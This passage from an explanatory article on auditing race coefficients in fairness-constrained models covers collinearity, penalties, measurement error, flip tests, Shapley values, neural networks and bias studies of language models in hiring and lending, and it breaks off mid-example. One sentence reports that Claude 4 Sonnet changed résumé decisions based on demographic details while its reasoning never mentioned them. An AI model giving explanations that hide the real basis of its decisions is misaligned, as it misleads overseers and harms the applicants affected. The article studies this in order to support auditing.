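Collinearity also affects importance scores. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) studied SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among a model's inputs. They found that retraining a model with a different random seed can reverse the ranking of two collinear inputs up to half the time, and they reported unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They conclude that SHAP-based audits for proxy discrimination are unreliable under collinearity. Unless some columns duplicate others, an ordinary logistic regression has a single best set of weights for a given dataset, so changing the seed has no effect,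 although a new sample can still change the weights.

That protection disappears when the software is limited to a few inputs. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) examined 1,000 good logistic models, each limited to ten of 1,000 simulated inputs. Feature 599 appeared in place of the highly correlated feature 600, with similar importance. Similarly, a sparse model may have no race coefficient only because the search happened to keep neighborhood instead.

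### Penalties spread the weight

A ridge penalty splits weight equally between two identical columns. Weights of 0.4 and 0 give the same predictions as 0.2 and 0.2, but their squares sum to 0.16 rather than 0.08, so even a tiny penalty leads to the equal split. With ten copies of the race column, each would get a tenth of the weight, and an auditor who read only one coefficient would miss most of the model's reliance on race.

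When two features are near-copies, the strength of the penalty determines how the model splits the weight between them. Suppose that without a penalty, the model in the 5,000-person example has coefficients of 0.4 for race and 0 for neighborhood. The default penalty in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, would narrow the difference between them by only about 3%. A penalty 31 times as strong would halve the difference but reduce the sum by just 5%, giving coefficients of about 0.29 for race and 0.09 for neighborhood. The model would then rely less on race directly but start using neighborhood as a proxy for it.

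An auditor can detect this by refitting the model at several penalty strengths. If the race coefficient changes a lot while accuracy barely changes, the penalty determines how weight is split between race and the features correlated with it. The coefficient on income in dollars is tiny, so without scaling, the penalty falls much more heavily on a 0-to-1 race indicator. If an audit refit needs a penalty, the race column is worth exempting from it.

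### Interactions move the zero point

Some models let the effect of race vary with another input:

score = βx + γA + δxA + b

Switching recorded race from 0 to 1 now changes the score by γ + δx, so γ alone gives the change only for people with x = 0. If x is age in years, those people are newborns. Suppose instead that x is the number of priors, γ is 0.4 and δ is −0.1. Being in group 1 then adds 0.4 to the score of someone with no priors, makes no difference at four priors, and subtracts 0.6 at ten. If an analyst recodes the input as priors minus four, the race coefficient becomes zero, although every decision stays the same.

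The auditor should check several values of x, as with the group-specific weights in the fair model of Tierny and colleagues, because an average alone can hide the effect. If half the people have no priors and half have eight, the changes are +0.4 and −0.4, which average to zero. The auditor should therefore report the average absolute change as well.

*Linear Model and Extensions* explains that an interaction term in a logistic model measures interaction on the odds-ratio scale, not the probability scale. Even without an interaction term, the effect of race on the probability varies from person to person, as it did for the two men in ProPublica's regression.

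### Noise in a legitimate factor gives race a weight

Suppose that repayment depends on a person's true financial position and not on race, but the lender has only a noisy measure of that position, such as self-reported income. A regression on reported income and race will still give race a nonzero coefficient, because the best guess of someone's true position lies between their own report and their group's average. The noisier the reports, the closer that guess is to the group average.

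Write r for the reliability of the measure, meaning the share of its variance within a group that reflects the true factor. If the true factor has a weight of β and group averages of m₀ and m₁, a linear regression gives

weight on the noisy measure = rβ

race coefficient = (1 − r)β(m₁ − m₀)

Logistic regression gives roughly the same result. With β = 1, a difference of 0.5 between the groups and a reliability of 0.8, the weight is 0.8 on the noisy feature and 0.1 on race. Noise alone could therefore have produced the race coefficient of 0.1 that the two-group example had before mitigation. At a reliability of 0.4, the weights are 0.4 and 0.3.

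Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the problem by simulating 120 summer days on which heat increased both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, giving a correlation of 0.49 between the two. Controlling for the recorded temperature removed the correlation, but controlling for people's ratings of the heat, which had a reliability of 0.4, left a correlation of 0.33. When they repeated the simulation 10,000 times, this spurious correlation was statistically significant in 92% of the runs.

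More data makes this error more likely. At a reliability of 0.8, Westfall and Yarkoni calculate a false-positive rate of 9% for 300 people, 16% for 3,000 and 25% for 30,000, compared with the usual 5%. The rate rises even though they assumed weaker correlations for the larger samples. With more data, the estimate of the race coefficient becomes more precise, but it still centers on (1 − r)β(m₁ − m₀) rather than zero.

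They also reported that false positives are most common when the measure is moderately reliable and become rarer when it is very poor. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* shows that this pattern is an artifact of assuming both variables are equally reliable, and derives the result without that assumption. In an audit, recorded race is often much more reliable than the legitimate factor, so the false coefficient on race grows as that factor is measured less reliably.

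In the COMPAS notebook, Black defendants averaged about 0.44 standard deviations more priors than other defendants, and priors had a weight of 0.85 per standard deviation. If priors were a noisy measure of some underlying tendency to be re-arrested, a rough calculation suggests that a little noise (a reliability of about 0.76) would be enough to produce the whole coefficient of 0.117 for Black relative to white defendants.

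Systematic error works differently from random noise. If the records overstate the factor for group 1 by an amount k, the race coefficient becomes

(1 − r)β(m₁ − m₀) − rβk

In the two-group example with a reliability of 0.8, the coefficient is exactly zero when k is 0.125, so two measurement errors can cancel without either being visible. When k is larger, the coefficient is negative, and using race partly corrects for errors in the records. This interpretation holds only if the recorded outcome is accurate, which may not be true of re-arrest.

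The race coefficient in these examples doesn't show that race affects the outcome, but a lender who deployed such a model would still score people by their group's average. To check whether measurement error explains the coefficient, the auditor can add repeated or better measures of the legitimate factor and see whether the coefficient shrinks. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which estimate the measurement error together with the effects. If no reliability estimate exists, the auditor can use the formula above to calculate the false coefficient for a range of plausible reliabilities.

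### The coefficient is not the causal effect of race

Changing only the race entry shows how that entry directly affects a model's prediction. It reveals much less about how race affected a person's life, because the other inputs stay fixed, even though race may have helped produce them. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) points out that unequal arrest rates can bias both the recorded outcome and the number of prior convictions.

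In the notebook's model, each prior adds 0.179 to the score. Suppose heavier policing gave a Black defendant one recorded prior that a white defendant with the same conduct would not have. Race then accounts for 0.117 + 0.179 = 0.296 of the score, about 2.5 times the race coefficient alone. After reweighing, the estimated race coefficient is −0.49, and the same sum is about −0.31. Part of the apparent 0.49 bonus would therefore compensate for an inflated record. We can't tell from the data how many priors to attribute to policing, so this calculation needs outside evidence.

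A race coefficient can also overstate the effect of race. The regression ProPublica fitted to COMPAS ratings has a coefficient of 0.477 for being Black, but *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* notes that COMPAS does not explicitly use race. COMPAS has many inputs that the regression lacks, and some of them may differ by race. The race coefficient in a logistic regression fitted to imitate a hidden model absorbs those differences, so it is not evidence that the model uses race directly.

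Auditors who want to make a causal claim should list the inputs that race may have affected and refit the model without them. Neither version necessarily gives the causal effect, but the difference between them shows how much the result depends on treating priors as a legitimate input. Dropping inputs also rescales the coefficients, so average marginal effects are better to compare.

### Equally good models can have different race coefficients

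A parity constraint and high accuracy do not always determine the race coefficient. Return to the two-group example and add the neighborhood indicator, which matches race for 95% of people and has no effect on the outcome. All three of these models give x a weight of 1 and equalize the groups' average scores:

| Race coefficient | Neighborhood weight | Constant | Selected in group 0 | Selected in group 1 | Accuracy lost to mitigation |
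|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.30 | 61.8% | 61.8% | 0.8 points |
| 0 | −0.56 | 0.33 | 61.8% | 61.7% | 1.0 points |
| +0.4 | −1.0 | 0.35 | 61.8% | 61.4% | 1.3 points |

The three models differ in accuracy by at most half a point, and an auditor testing a few hundred people could not tell them apart on either measure. But the race coefficient is negative in one model, absent in another and positive in the third. In the third model, members of group 1 gain 0.4 points for their race, but most of them lose one point for their neighborhood.

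A Rashomon set is the collection of models whose accuracy is close to the best. In *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets*, Langlade, Ferry and colleagues (2025) searched such sets for simple scoring systems and decision diagrams. They found that among models within one percentage point of the best training accuracy, some strongly favored a protected group and others strongly disfavored it.

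A modest coefficient can decide a prediction. One scoring system for credit default gives 5 points for each of two late payments and 2 points for being female, and predicts default if the total exceeds 10. A man with both late payments and no other points scores 10 and is not predicted to default, while a woman with the same record scores 12 and is. Yet the overall predicted default rates for men and women differ by only 4.6 percentage points.

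The most direct recent evidence on coefficients comes from *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026), a study of RisCanvi, which Catalan prisons use to assess the risk of reoffending. Singh and Castillo built 78 alternative scoring systems with similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between groups. The coefficients varied widely, but two randomly chosen systems gave the same answer for 91% of people, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70%. The disagreements mostly involved people close to the threshold.

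This result is not direct evidence about race coefficients, because the groups were based on age, sex and nationality. Some of the variation may also reflect scale, since doubling every weight in a scoring system, including the constant, changes no decisions. Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements made the models more alike, and note that earlier studies of COMPAS data often found much more disagreement. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) derives the probability that an individual's prediction changes from one equally accurate model to another.

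Studies of COMPAS show that good models can differ in how much they rely on race, though the models studied had no parity constraint. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* modeled the tool's violent-crime scores for 3,373 Black and white defendants. Among flexible models with errors up to about 10% above a reference model's, scrambling race and sex together increased the error by 0% to 56%, compared with 77% to 261% for age, priors and felony charges together. *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) found that in some competing models, being Black contributed negatively to the explanation of why one defendant scored higher than another.

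The type of model also affects which inputs appear important. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared models that made identical predictions across 24 datasets. In 35% of the comparisons, their rankings of the inputs had a correlation below 0.5. Models of the same type mostly agreed, while tree-based and linear models often did not. For one defendant whom both types rated high-risk, the tree-based model attributed the rating mainly to prior convictions and the logistic regression attributed it mainly to age. Matching a hidden model's predictions is therefore weak evidence that a logistic regression weights the inputs the same way.

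*The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that logistic regression's importance rankings were more stable than those of complex models. But a ranking by size can miss a change of sign, the change that matters most in an audit. Race could keep its rank while its coefficient goes from 0.5 to −0.5.

Multiplicity weakens the defense that parity or accuracy required the deployed model's race coefficient, though it doesn't make the coefficient itself uncertain. An auditor can test this defense by fixing the race coefficient at several values, refitting the other weights under the same parity constraint, and recording the accuracy each time. If accuracy barely changes between −0.5 and zero, the developer could have avoided using race directly, though the alternative model may rely more on proxies.

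### What each size of coefficient supports

The size of a race coefficient should be judged relative to the model's other weights. In the COMPAS notebook, the estimated race coefficient after reweighing is −0.49, about four times its size before mitigation, and its effect is as large as that of 2.7 prior offenses. A coefficient of zero needs the most checking, because Tierny and colleagues obtain one in a model that still treats the groups differently by giving them unequal constants.

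| Race coefficient | What an auditor can conclude | What the coefficient cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | This column does not affect the score, provided no interaction term contains it. | Race may still act through group-specific constants, separate thresholds or leftover race columns. Proxy use may be large. |
| Small | Recorded race moves the score a little and changes decisions only for people near the threshold. With an interaction, this applies only at the zero point. | A penalty or collinearity may have moved weight onto proxies. In a refitted model, noise in another input may explain the whole coefficient. |
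| Large | The model uses race directly, and people who differ only in recorded race get clearly different scores, again at the zero point if there is an interaction. | Race may have no causal effect on the outcome. Other inputs may offset the coefficient for most people, and an equally accurate model under the same parity constraint may not need it. |

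## Checking the reading with tests that do not use coefficients

An auditor can check a reading of the coefficients by testing how the system treats people. Every such test has blind spots, so running several is worthwhile.

### The flip test in practice

The flip test changes only the recorded race of each person and counts how many decisions change.

1. Take a sample of real cases that the developer did not use for training, and run them through the whole system, including data cleaning, thresholds and any later adjustments.
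2. Change race everywhere the system stores it and run the same cases again. In the reweighted COMPAS model, turning a Black defendant into a white one means setting the Caucasian column to 1, because no African-American column is left.
3. Count the changed decisions separately for each group and each direction.
4. If the system decides partly at random, as exponentiated gradient does, compare each person's probability of a "yes" under the two races instead of single draws.

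The test needs to cover the whole system. Suppose the system in the two-group example applies the best group thresholds. Flipping race in the model file alone, with one threshold for everybody, changes about 4% of decisions. Flipping it in the full system changes 18%. In every changed decision, the person gets a "yes" as a member of group 0 and a "no" as a member of group 1. This affects about 20% of group 0 and 17% of group 1.

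If changing only the race input changes even one decision in a system without randomness, the system uses race directly. It may still use race if no decision changes, because a race coefficient of 0.3 changes nobody's decision when every score is more than 0.3 from the threshold. The auditor should therefore also record changes in the score. *Software Engineering Principles for Fairer Systems* (2025) uses the share of changed decisions, or "flip rate", as a measure of individual fairness alongside the usual group measures.

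The flip test changes only race, so it can't detect proxy use, and a race-blind model always passes it. An auditor can extend the test by changing suspected proxies along with race. One of the fair models in the neighborhood example has coefficients of +0.4 on race and −1.0 on neighborhood. Among people whose neighborhood matches their race, switching race alone changes about 15% of decisions and makes the model appear to favor group 1. Switching both changes about 22% and makes it appear to favor group 0. The result depends on which inputs the auditor changes, and some of the altered records may combine traits that few real people have.

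Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, gave four small language models 8,373 real mortgage applications twice, changing only the neighborhood details. One version described the actual neighborhood, where many residents were Black, Hispanic or Asian. The other described a mostly white neighborhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar relative income. Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of the applications from Hispanic neighborhoods in New York, but 34.0% of the same applications when the neighborhood was mostly white. The prompts stated the neighborhood's minority percentage, so this is evidence that the model responds to an explicit racial figure, not to a subtle proxy. The prompts also left out credit scores, which may have made the models rely more on the neighborhood.

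Another of the four models, Mistral-7B, denied both versions at nearly the same rate but gave more reasons for denial when the neighborhood was not mostly white. For Hispanic neighborhoods in New York, it averaged 3.47 reasons instead of 2.56. A flip test that records only decisions would miss this difference.

In résumé tests, auditors usually change the applicant's name. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tests fourteen language models, set to give deterministic answers, on paired résumés. If a model's answer stays the same when the name changes, the model may not have recognized the name as a sign of race. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) therefore checks how often models can identify an applicant's race, both from the full profile and from the name alone.

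### Rankings within each group

The next test compares how the models before and after mitigation rank people of the same race. The auditor scores the same people with both models and counts how many pairs within each group the two models rank in opposite order. If the auditor also knows the outcomes, comparing the models' AUCs within each group shows whether the new ranking is better or worse.

Mitigation through proxies reorders people within a group, while a race coefficient or separate thresholds do not. The ranking test therefore complements the flip test, as three fair versions of the two-group model show. Here z is the irrelevant feature from the earlier example, and N is the neighborhood indicator that matches race for 95% of people:

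| Score after mitigation | Decisions changed by the flip test | Same-group pairs reordered |
|---|---|---|
| x − 0.5A + 0.3 | 18% | 0% |
| 0.8x − 0.4z + 0.3 | 0% | 15% |
| x − 0.56N + 0.33 | 0% | 1.5% |

The last model nearly passes both tests. Its proxy matches race so closely that almost everyone in a group gets the same adjustment. As a result, few pairs change order.

*Reranking individuals* (2024) reports that mitigation methods make significant changes within groups, which currently go unnoticed. It proposes that, if the records are unbiased within each group, developers should not use methods that alter the data or the training unless those methods improve the rankings within groups. The records do not meet this condition if police record more priors for residents of one neighborhood than for people of the same race elsewhere. In that case the original ranking is wrong, and some reordering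 may be an improvement.

### Who gained and who lost

An auditor can catch the neighborhood model by examining the people whose decisions changed.

1. Run the models from before and after mitigation on the same people.
2. Within each racial group, separate those who gained a "yes", those who lost one and those whose decision stayed the same.
3. Compare the inputs of these people. Those whose decision stayed the same should have had similar scores before mitigation, because people near the threshold are always the most likely to change.
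4. Refit the original model on a few bootstrap samples to see how many decisions change without any mitigation.

In the neighborhood model, mitigation changes about 12% of decisions. Everyone who gains a "yes" lives in the neighborhood where most residents belong to group 0, and everyone who loses one lives in the other neighborhood. Some members of group 0 lose a "yes" because of where they live. In the model with z, the members of group 0 who lose a "yes" have an average z of about 1.7, compared with 0 for the whole group. Lipton and colleagues used this kind of comparison to find the women their constrained admissions model rejected for having features more typical of men.

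A profile can't always separate direct use of race from proxy use. Only about 3% of the changed decisions in the neighborhood model involve someone whose neighborhood and race don't match, so in a small sample the changes would seem to follow race itself. The flip test can distinguish the two, because it changes no decisions in the neighborhood model.

The comparison also requires the original model. If the developer didn't keep it, the auditor needs the training data to refit it.

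### Shapley attributions

Shapley values take the difference between one person's score and the average score and divide it among the inputs. The method reveals the inputs one at a time and records how much the expected score changes each time. An input's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. If race is one of two inputs, it is revealed first in one order and second in the other, so its value is the average of two changes.

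The result depends on how the method fills in the inputs it has not yet revealed. It can draw their values from everyone in the data, or only from people who match the person on the inputs revealed so far. These approaches give the same answer when the inputs are independent, but can give very different answers when inputs are associated with race.

Take the fair score x − 0.5A, leaving out the constant, and a member of group 1 with x = 0.25. The average score is zero, and people with this value of x are equally likely to belong to either group. The expected scores are:

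| Inputs revealed | Others drawn from everyone | Others drawn from matching people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Race | 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25 | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 |
| x | 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 | 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 |
| Both | −0.25 | −0.25 |

When the method draws from everyone, revealing race changes the score by −0.25 whether race is revealed before or after x, so race gets all of the difference. When it draws from matching people, revealing race first changes nothing, because the model gives the groups the same average score. Race then gets only half of the difference, −0.125, and x gets the other half.

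Drawing missing features from people who match on the known ones can also give race a nonzero value in a model that doesn't use it. If the score is x, learning that someone belongs to group 1 raises the expected score from 0.25 to 0.5, an increase of 0.25. Race adds 0 once x is known, so its value is the average of the two, 0.125. This value comes from the association between x and race.

To check for direct use of race with Shapley values, an auditor should draw replacement values for the inputs from the whole population. In a model without interactions, the Shapley value of race on the log-odds scale is then γ(A − q), where γ is the coefficient on race, A is 1 for people in group 1 and 0 for others, and q is the share of people in group 1. The auditor therefore learns nothing beyond the coefficient. The method is more useful for models whose weights are hard to read, but it tests combinations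 of inputs that may never occur together. Many charts show average absolute values, which hide the sign, so the auditor should calculate signed averages for each group. Developers can build explanations that understate a feature's role, so auditors should not rely on attributions alone.

### Access and estimated race

| Test | Access needed | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip test | Queries to the whole system, with control of the race field | Direct use, including separate thresholds | Proxy use |
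| Within-group rankings | Scores from both models and race labels | Mitigation that sorts people by proxies | Uniform adjustments by race and near-perfect proxies |
| Changed decisions | Inputs, decisions from both models and race labels, or training data to refit the original | Who gained, who lost and how they differ | Reliance that mitigation left unchanged |
| Shapley values | Many queries and a representative sample of inputs | The role of race in individual scores | Proxy use, if the method draws from everyone |

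None of these tests requires the weights, although having them makes the calculations faster and more exact.

The flip test still works when nobody knows the applicants' true race, because the auditor can run every case with each value of the race field. The auditor needs race labels only to break the results down by group. If the system predicts race from names and addresses, the auditor has to change either the prediction or the names and addresses used to make it.

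Estimated race causes more trouble for the ranking test. Suppose the race labels are right for 80% of people in each estimated group, and the errors are unrelated to x. About a third of the pairs in an estimated group then contain people of different races. The fair model x − 0.5A + 0.3 reorders nobody within the true groups, but it would appear to reorder about 5% of pairs. Mislabeling also mixes people who gained with people who lost, so the profile of changed decisions is less clear.

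### What replaces the coefficient in a neural network

ResNet50, a widely used image network, passes each photo through a series of layers that turn it into 2,048 numbers. The final score is a weighted sum of these numbers, much as in logistic regression, but the numbers have no predefined meaning, so no single weight is the race coefficient. An auditor can instead look for a combination of the numbers that predicts race and test whether that combination influences the model's decisions.

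Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, did this for networks trained under demographic parity. They used CelebA, a set of 202,599 photos of celebrities' faces, and nine of its yes-or-no labels, such as "male", "young", "smiling" and "attractive". Each experiment took one label as the target and another as the protected attribute, which gave 72 combinations. During training, they added this penalty to the usual loss:

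λ × (average probability in group 1 − average probability in group 0)²

A larger λ enforces parity more strongly. For each combination, they trained networks at 12 values of λ, froze them, and fitted a logistic regression to predict the protected attribute from the last layer.

As λ rose, the protected attribute could be recovered more accurately in 71 of the 72 experiments, and the trend was statistically significant in 62. The one negative trend was not significant. When the target was attractiveness and the protected attribute was sex, accuracy in recovering sex rose by more than 8 percentage points to 98%. Networks whose outputs treated the groups more equally therefore separated the groups more clearly internally.

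None of the CelebA attributes was race, but Lohaus and colleagues found the same pattern on FairFace, a set of 108,501 photos annotated by race. They reduced the race categories to white and non-white. They also found the pattern when they changed the training labels instead of adding a penalty.

Good recovery doesn't prove that the network uses the attribute. To test this, Lohaus and colleagues built a network with two outputs, or "heads". One head, f, predicts the target, and the other, g, predicts the protected attribute, with values close to 0 or 1. They then combined the two:

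F = f + a₁g + a₂

This has the same form as the fair logistic regression, with a guess of race in place of recorded race and a₁ in place of γ. Both heads are weighted sums of the same last-layer numbers, so they can be merged into a single output. The merged network has the same structure as an ordinary one, so nobody could tell from that structure that it adjusts scores by group.

Suppose a₁ is −1 and a₂ is 0.5. Someone with f = 0.2 gets a score of 0.7 and a "yes" if they appear to belong to group 0, but −0.3 and a "no" if they appear to belong to group 1. The decision changes in the same way for anyone whose f is between −0.5 and 0.5.

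To find such people for a network trained under a parity penalty, Lohaus and colleagues chose a₁ and a₂ so that the two-headed model imitated that network's decisions. For attractiveness and sex, the two-headed model matched those decisions about as closely as a second fair network trained from a different random starting point did. They then ran what amounts to a flip test on apparent group, replacing each person's g with the other group's median and checking whether the decision changed.

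For the fairest networks, up to 30% of decisions changed, compared with about 7% when the network was only retrained from a new starting point. When the penalty barely reduced the gap, as in one experiment with smiling, few decisions changed and the result was inconclusive.

Lohaus and colleagues say their method can't prove that a particular person received a different decision because of the protected attribute, since retraining also changes some decisions. The method supports a conclusion about the system as a whole, and they argue that the system is likely to be unlawful in many US settings.

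Their results fit the prediction that an accurate model under parity will approximate separate thresholds for each group if its inputs reveal the group. The effect may be weaker with loan records, because race is harder to predict from them than sex is from photos, where prediction is almost perfect. Lohaus and colleagues also don't expect the finding to hold for fair representation learning, which trains the last layer to contain no information about the protected attribute. They leave open whether earlier layers still contain that information.

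### Race inside language models

Language models rarely receive a race field, but they can infer race from a name or a college. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) found that a university's name, such as Howard or Brigham Young, produced a strong race signal inside the model Mistral. To find out whether such a signal affects the model's decisions, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the decisions change.

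Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, searched a model's internal activations for a set of directions that carries race. Swapping the contents of these directions between two applicants should have the same effect on the decision as swapping the applicants' names. The match was 74% to 85%. Replacing the contents with an average over applicants reduced racial bias in a small Gemma model by 37% to 57%, which is good evidence that the model had been using those directions. But the search worked best with 500 of the model's 2,048 dimensions, so the set may contain much more than race. Changing the format of the prompt could also make the method fail.

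*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that hiring models that seemed fair in simple tests became biased when the prompt included realistic details about the company. Interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favor of Black and female applicants. For open models, Karvonen and Marks calculated the average difference in activations between prompts about Black and white people, then moved every applicant's activations to the midpoint along that direction. Together with the same edit for sex, this reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points. It also worked when the only clue to race was a college affiliation, although they had not used colleges to find the direction.

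Reading a model's explanations is a poor substitute for a flip test because the explanations may not reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the applicant's demographic details changed, but its reasoning never mentioned those details as a factor.

In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) used coefficients to analyze an experiment. They asked 29 language models to choose one résumé from each pair, with each candidate's race stated, then fitted a logistic regression to the choices. Because they assigned race independently of qualifications, their race coefficient is good evidence that the stated race affected the choices, unlike the one in ProPublica's regression. In models with alignment training, which adapts a model to human norms, the coefficient for Black candidates was 0.079,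 which means about 8% higher odds of selection.

In ten matched comparisons, alignment training increased this coefficient by 413%, but the weights on qualifications also grew, by 235% to 352%, because the original models hardly responded to anything in the résumés. Relative to qualifications, the weight on race grew by only about 13% to 53%. Wang and colleagues also examined the layers of one of the models, Olmo-3-32B, and found that alignment had little effect on the race signal in the early layers but made it push more strongly toward selecting Black candidates in the later ones.

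Effects of race can also partly cancel out, so the total effect can hide them. *PopResume* (2026) divides the effect of race on résumé scores into a direct part and an indirect part that runs through other characteristics. For software developers, Llama-3.1-8B had a direct effect of 0.55 and an indirect effect of −0.96, which left a total of −0.41.

A model can contain a race signal that doesn't show in its decisions. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Gemma-3-12B pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. Across 1,500 pairs, it approved 27.27% of the applications with typically white names and 27.13% of those with typically Black names. Only 22 pairs received different decisions, 12 favoring the white name and 10 the Black name, which is about the split chance would produce. Yet the average difference between the model's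 activations for the two groups grew through the layers, then almost disappeared in the last one.

When Tripathy and Buckmann multiplied this difference by 40 and added it to the middle layers, the model denied nearly all the applicants with white names it had previously approved. The reverse change had much less effect on applicants with Black names. This experiment shows that the signal could affect decisions, but not that it does so in normal use. The difference was only about 1% of the size of the activations, so multiplying it by 40 was a very large change. As a control, they repeated the test with names from the same racial group and found much weaker effects. But those differences were smaller, so the control does not rule out that any change as large as the original one would have disrupted the decisions.

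They also searched for a race feature with sparse autoencoders, which try to break a model's activations down into interpretable parts, and found none. Information about race may be spread across many features, so failing to find a single race feature is weak evidence that a model ignores race.

In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) measured how strongly three small models internally represented a person as an expert. They report that demographic details shifted this measure even though hiring rates did not differ significantly between groups. Their evidence on race is weaker than this suggests, because they report no significant differences by race or gender in the caption to their main results.

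## Judging and reporting the reliance on race

A lender and a critic can agree that a model has a race coefficient of −0.5 and still disagree about whether it wrongs anyone. The answer depends on moral views, which can't be derived from the coefficients, and on laws that differ by country and type of decision. Several American rules changed in 2026.

### Open use of race or hidden proxies

Lipton and colleagues argue that an institution that wants more equal selection rates is better off using race openly, with a separate threshold for each group. They argue that this is more accurate and that policymakers can debate two thresholds more easily than the tuning parameter of a constrained training method. Policymakers can also choose thresholds that leave the disadvantaged group no worse off.

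A rule can achieve parity without refusing anyone who would otherwise have been selected. In the two-group example, the score x − 0.5A + 0.6 selects 72.6% of both groups, which was group 1's original rate, and lowers accuracy by about 1.6 points. The most accurate parity rule, x − 0.5A + 0.3, lowers accuracy by only 0.8 points but refuses some members of group 1 who would otherwise have been selected. The race coefficient is −0.5 in both rules, yet a member of group 1 has a much stronger complaint about the second. A bank with spare capital may be able to choose the first rule, but an employer with a fixed number of jobs can't.

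Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, prove that a college that wants to admit more Black students should use the same race-aware predictions as a college that cares only about admitted students' college grades, and then apply different cutoffs by race. In data on American students followed from eighth grade, admitting students by race-aware predictions gave better college grades than admitting them by race-blind predictions, for any given share of Black students. This was partly because the race-blind predictor misranked Black applicants relative to one another.

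A single race coefficient gives little of this last benefit, because it shifts the score of everyone in a group by the same amount. A logistic regression needs interactions with race or separate weights for each group to change the order within a group.

The case for open use also assumes that the predictions are good. Lipton and colleagues concede that their theory requires complete knowledge of the true probabilities, and that past discrimination often taints the recorded outcomes. They also show that parity can be a poor guide, using the example of Asian students in the United States, who are over-represented in higher education and, the paper argues, also face discrimination there. A constraint that pushed these students' numbers toward their population share would lower their scores further.

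### When the same record means different things

Another defense of a race term is that the same record can mean different things in different groups. Suppose coaching raises test scores by 0.3 in group 0 without raising ability, and nobody in group 1 gets coaching. A test score of 1.0 in group 0 reflects an ability of 0.7, while a score of 0.8 in group 1 reflects an ability of 0.8. A race-blind model ranks these two people in the wrong order, and a race coefficient of 0.3 corrects the ranking.

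In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this reasoning for sex. It allowed COMPAS to use sex because doing so made the scores more accurate. Women tend to reoffend less often than men with similar records, so a model that ignores sex overstates women's risk.

Critics can reply that the correction is right only on average. A member of group 0 who never had coaching still loses 0.3 relative to group 1. If the institution can find out who had coaching, it can use that information instead, and the race coefficient should fall to zero.

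If the recorded outcomes are accurate, this defense also covers only part of a mitigated model's reliance on race, because an ordinary regression with race as an input already corrects for average differences in what a record means. In the two-group example, that correction is the original coefficient of 0.1. The parity constraint then changes the coefficient by −0.6, an amount that depends on the gap in average scores, not on what x means in each group.

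Someone who defends the whole adjustment as a correction therefore has to argue that the recorded outcomes are biased. That is plausible for re-arrests, but the bias would have to be large. In the COMPAS notebook, reweighing should lower the coefficient for Black defendants by about 0.61. The full reduction is justified only if unequal policing multiplies a Black defendant's odds of re-arrest by e^0.61, or about 1.84, relative to other defendants with the same inputs and later conduct. The COMPAS data aren't enough to confirm or rule this out.

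### Like records, different decisions

Opponents of any race term argue that treating people with the same record differently because of race is discrimination, whichever group it helps. Under the score x − 0.5A + 0.3, a person with x = 0.1 gets a "yes" in group 0 and a "no" in group 1. The person in group 1 did nothing to cause the difference between the groups' averages, but is turned down to close it. The "yes" may also go to a member of group 0 who never suffered any disadvantage.

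A defender of parity can reply that equal records do not make two people alike if the records are biased, and that closing the gap through proxies also treats people differently.

These replies are weaker when the records are sound. An institution can then narrow the gap without a race term by recruiting more widely, offering training or dropping inputs that predict little. None of these steps guarantees parity, so the choice depends partly on how much equal rates matter.

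### Removing direct and proxy effects

One compromise is to remove the influence of race from the predictions without forcing the rates to be equal. Pope and Sydnor proposed fitting the model with race as an input, then giving everyone the same value for race when making predictions. In *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (2020), Yang and Dobbie recommend this method for criminal justice, along with an alternative, which is to fit the weights on white defendants only and apply them to everyone. In New York City pretrial data, both methods led to fewer detentions of Black defendants than commonly used algorithms did.

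In the two-group example, the first method selects 52.0% of group 0 and 70.9% of group 1, a ratio of 0.73 compared with 0.69 before. The method satisfies people who object to race affecting the weights, but not those who want equal rates. It also does not correct any bias in x, so if police have recorded extra priors for Black defendants, those priors still count in full.

An auditor can recognize such a model fairly easily, because a flip test changes no decisions and the weights on the other inputs match those of an unconstrained regression that includes race.

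### The birth calculator

One widely used medical model shows how these arguments apply to published weights. Many women who have had a caesarean can attempt a vaginal birth in a later pregnancy, and doctors use a calculator to estimate the chance of success. Grobman and colleagues (2007), in *Development of a nomogram for prediction of vaginal birth after cesarean delivery*, fitted it to the records of 7,660 women. The score is

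3.766 − 0.039 × age − 0.060 × BMI − 0.671 (if Black) − 0.680 (if Hispanic) + 0.888 (any earlier vaginal birth) + 1.003 (vaginal birth since the caesarean) − 0.632 (if the reason for the caesarean may recur)

BMI is body mass index before pregnancy. The coefficient for Black women has the same effect as 17 more years of age or 11 more points of BMI. For a 30-year-old with a BMI of 25 and no earlier vaginal birth, the calculator gives these chances:

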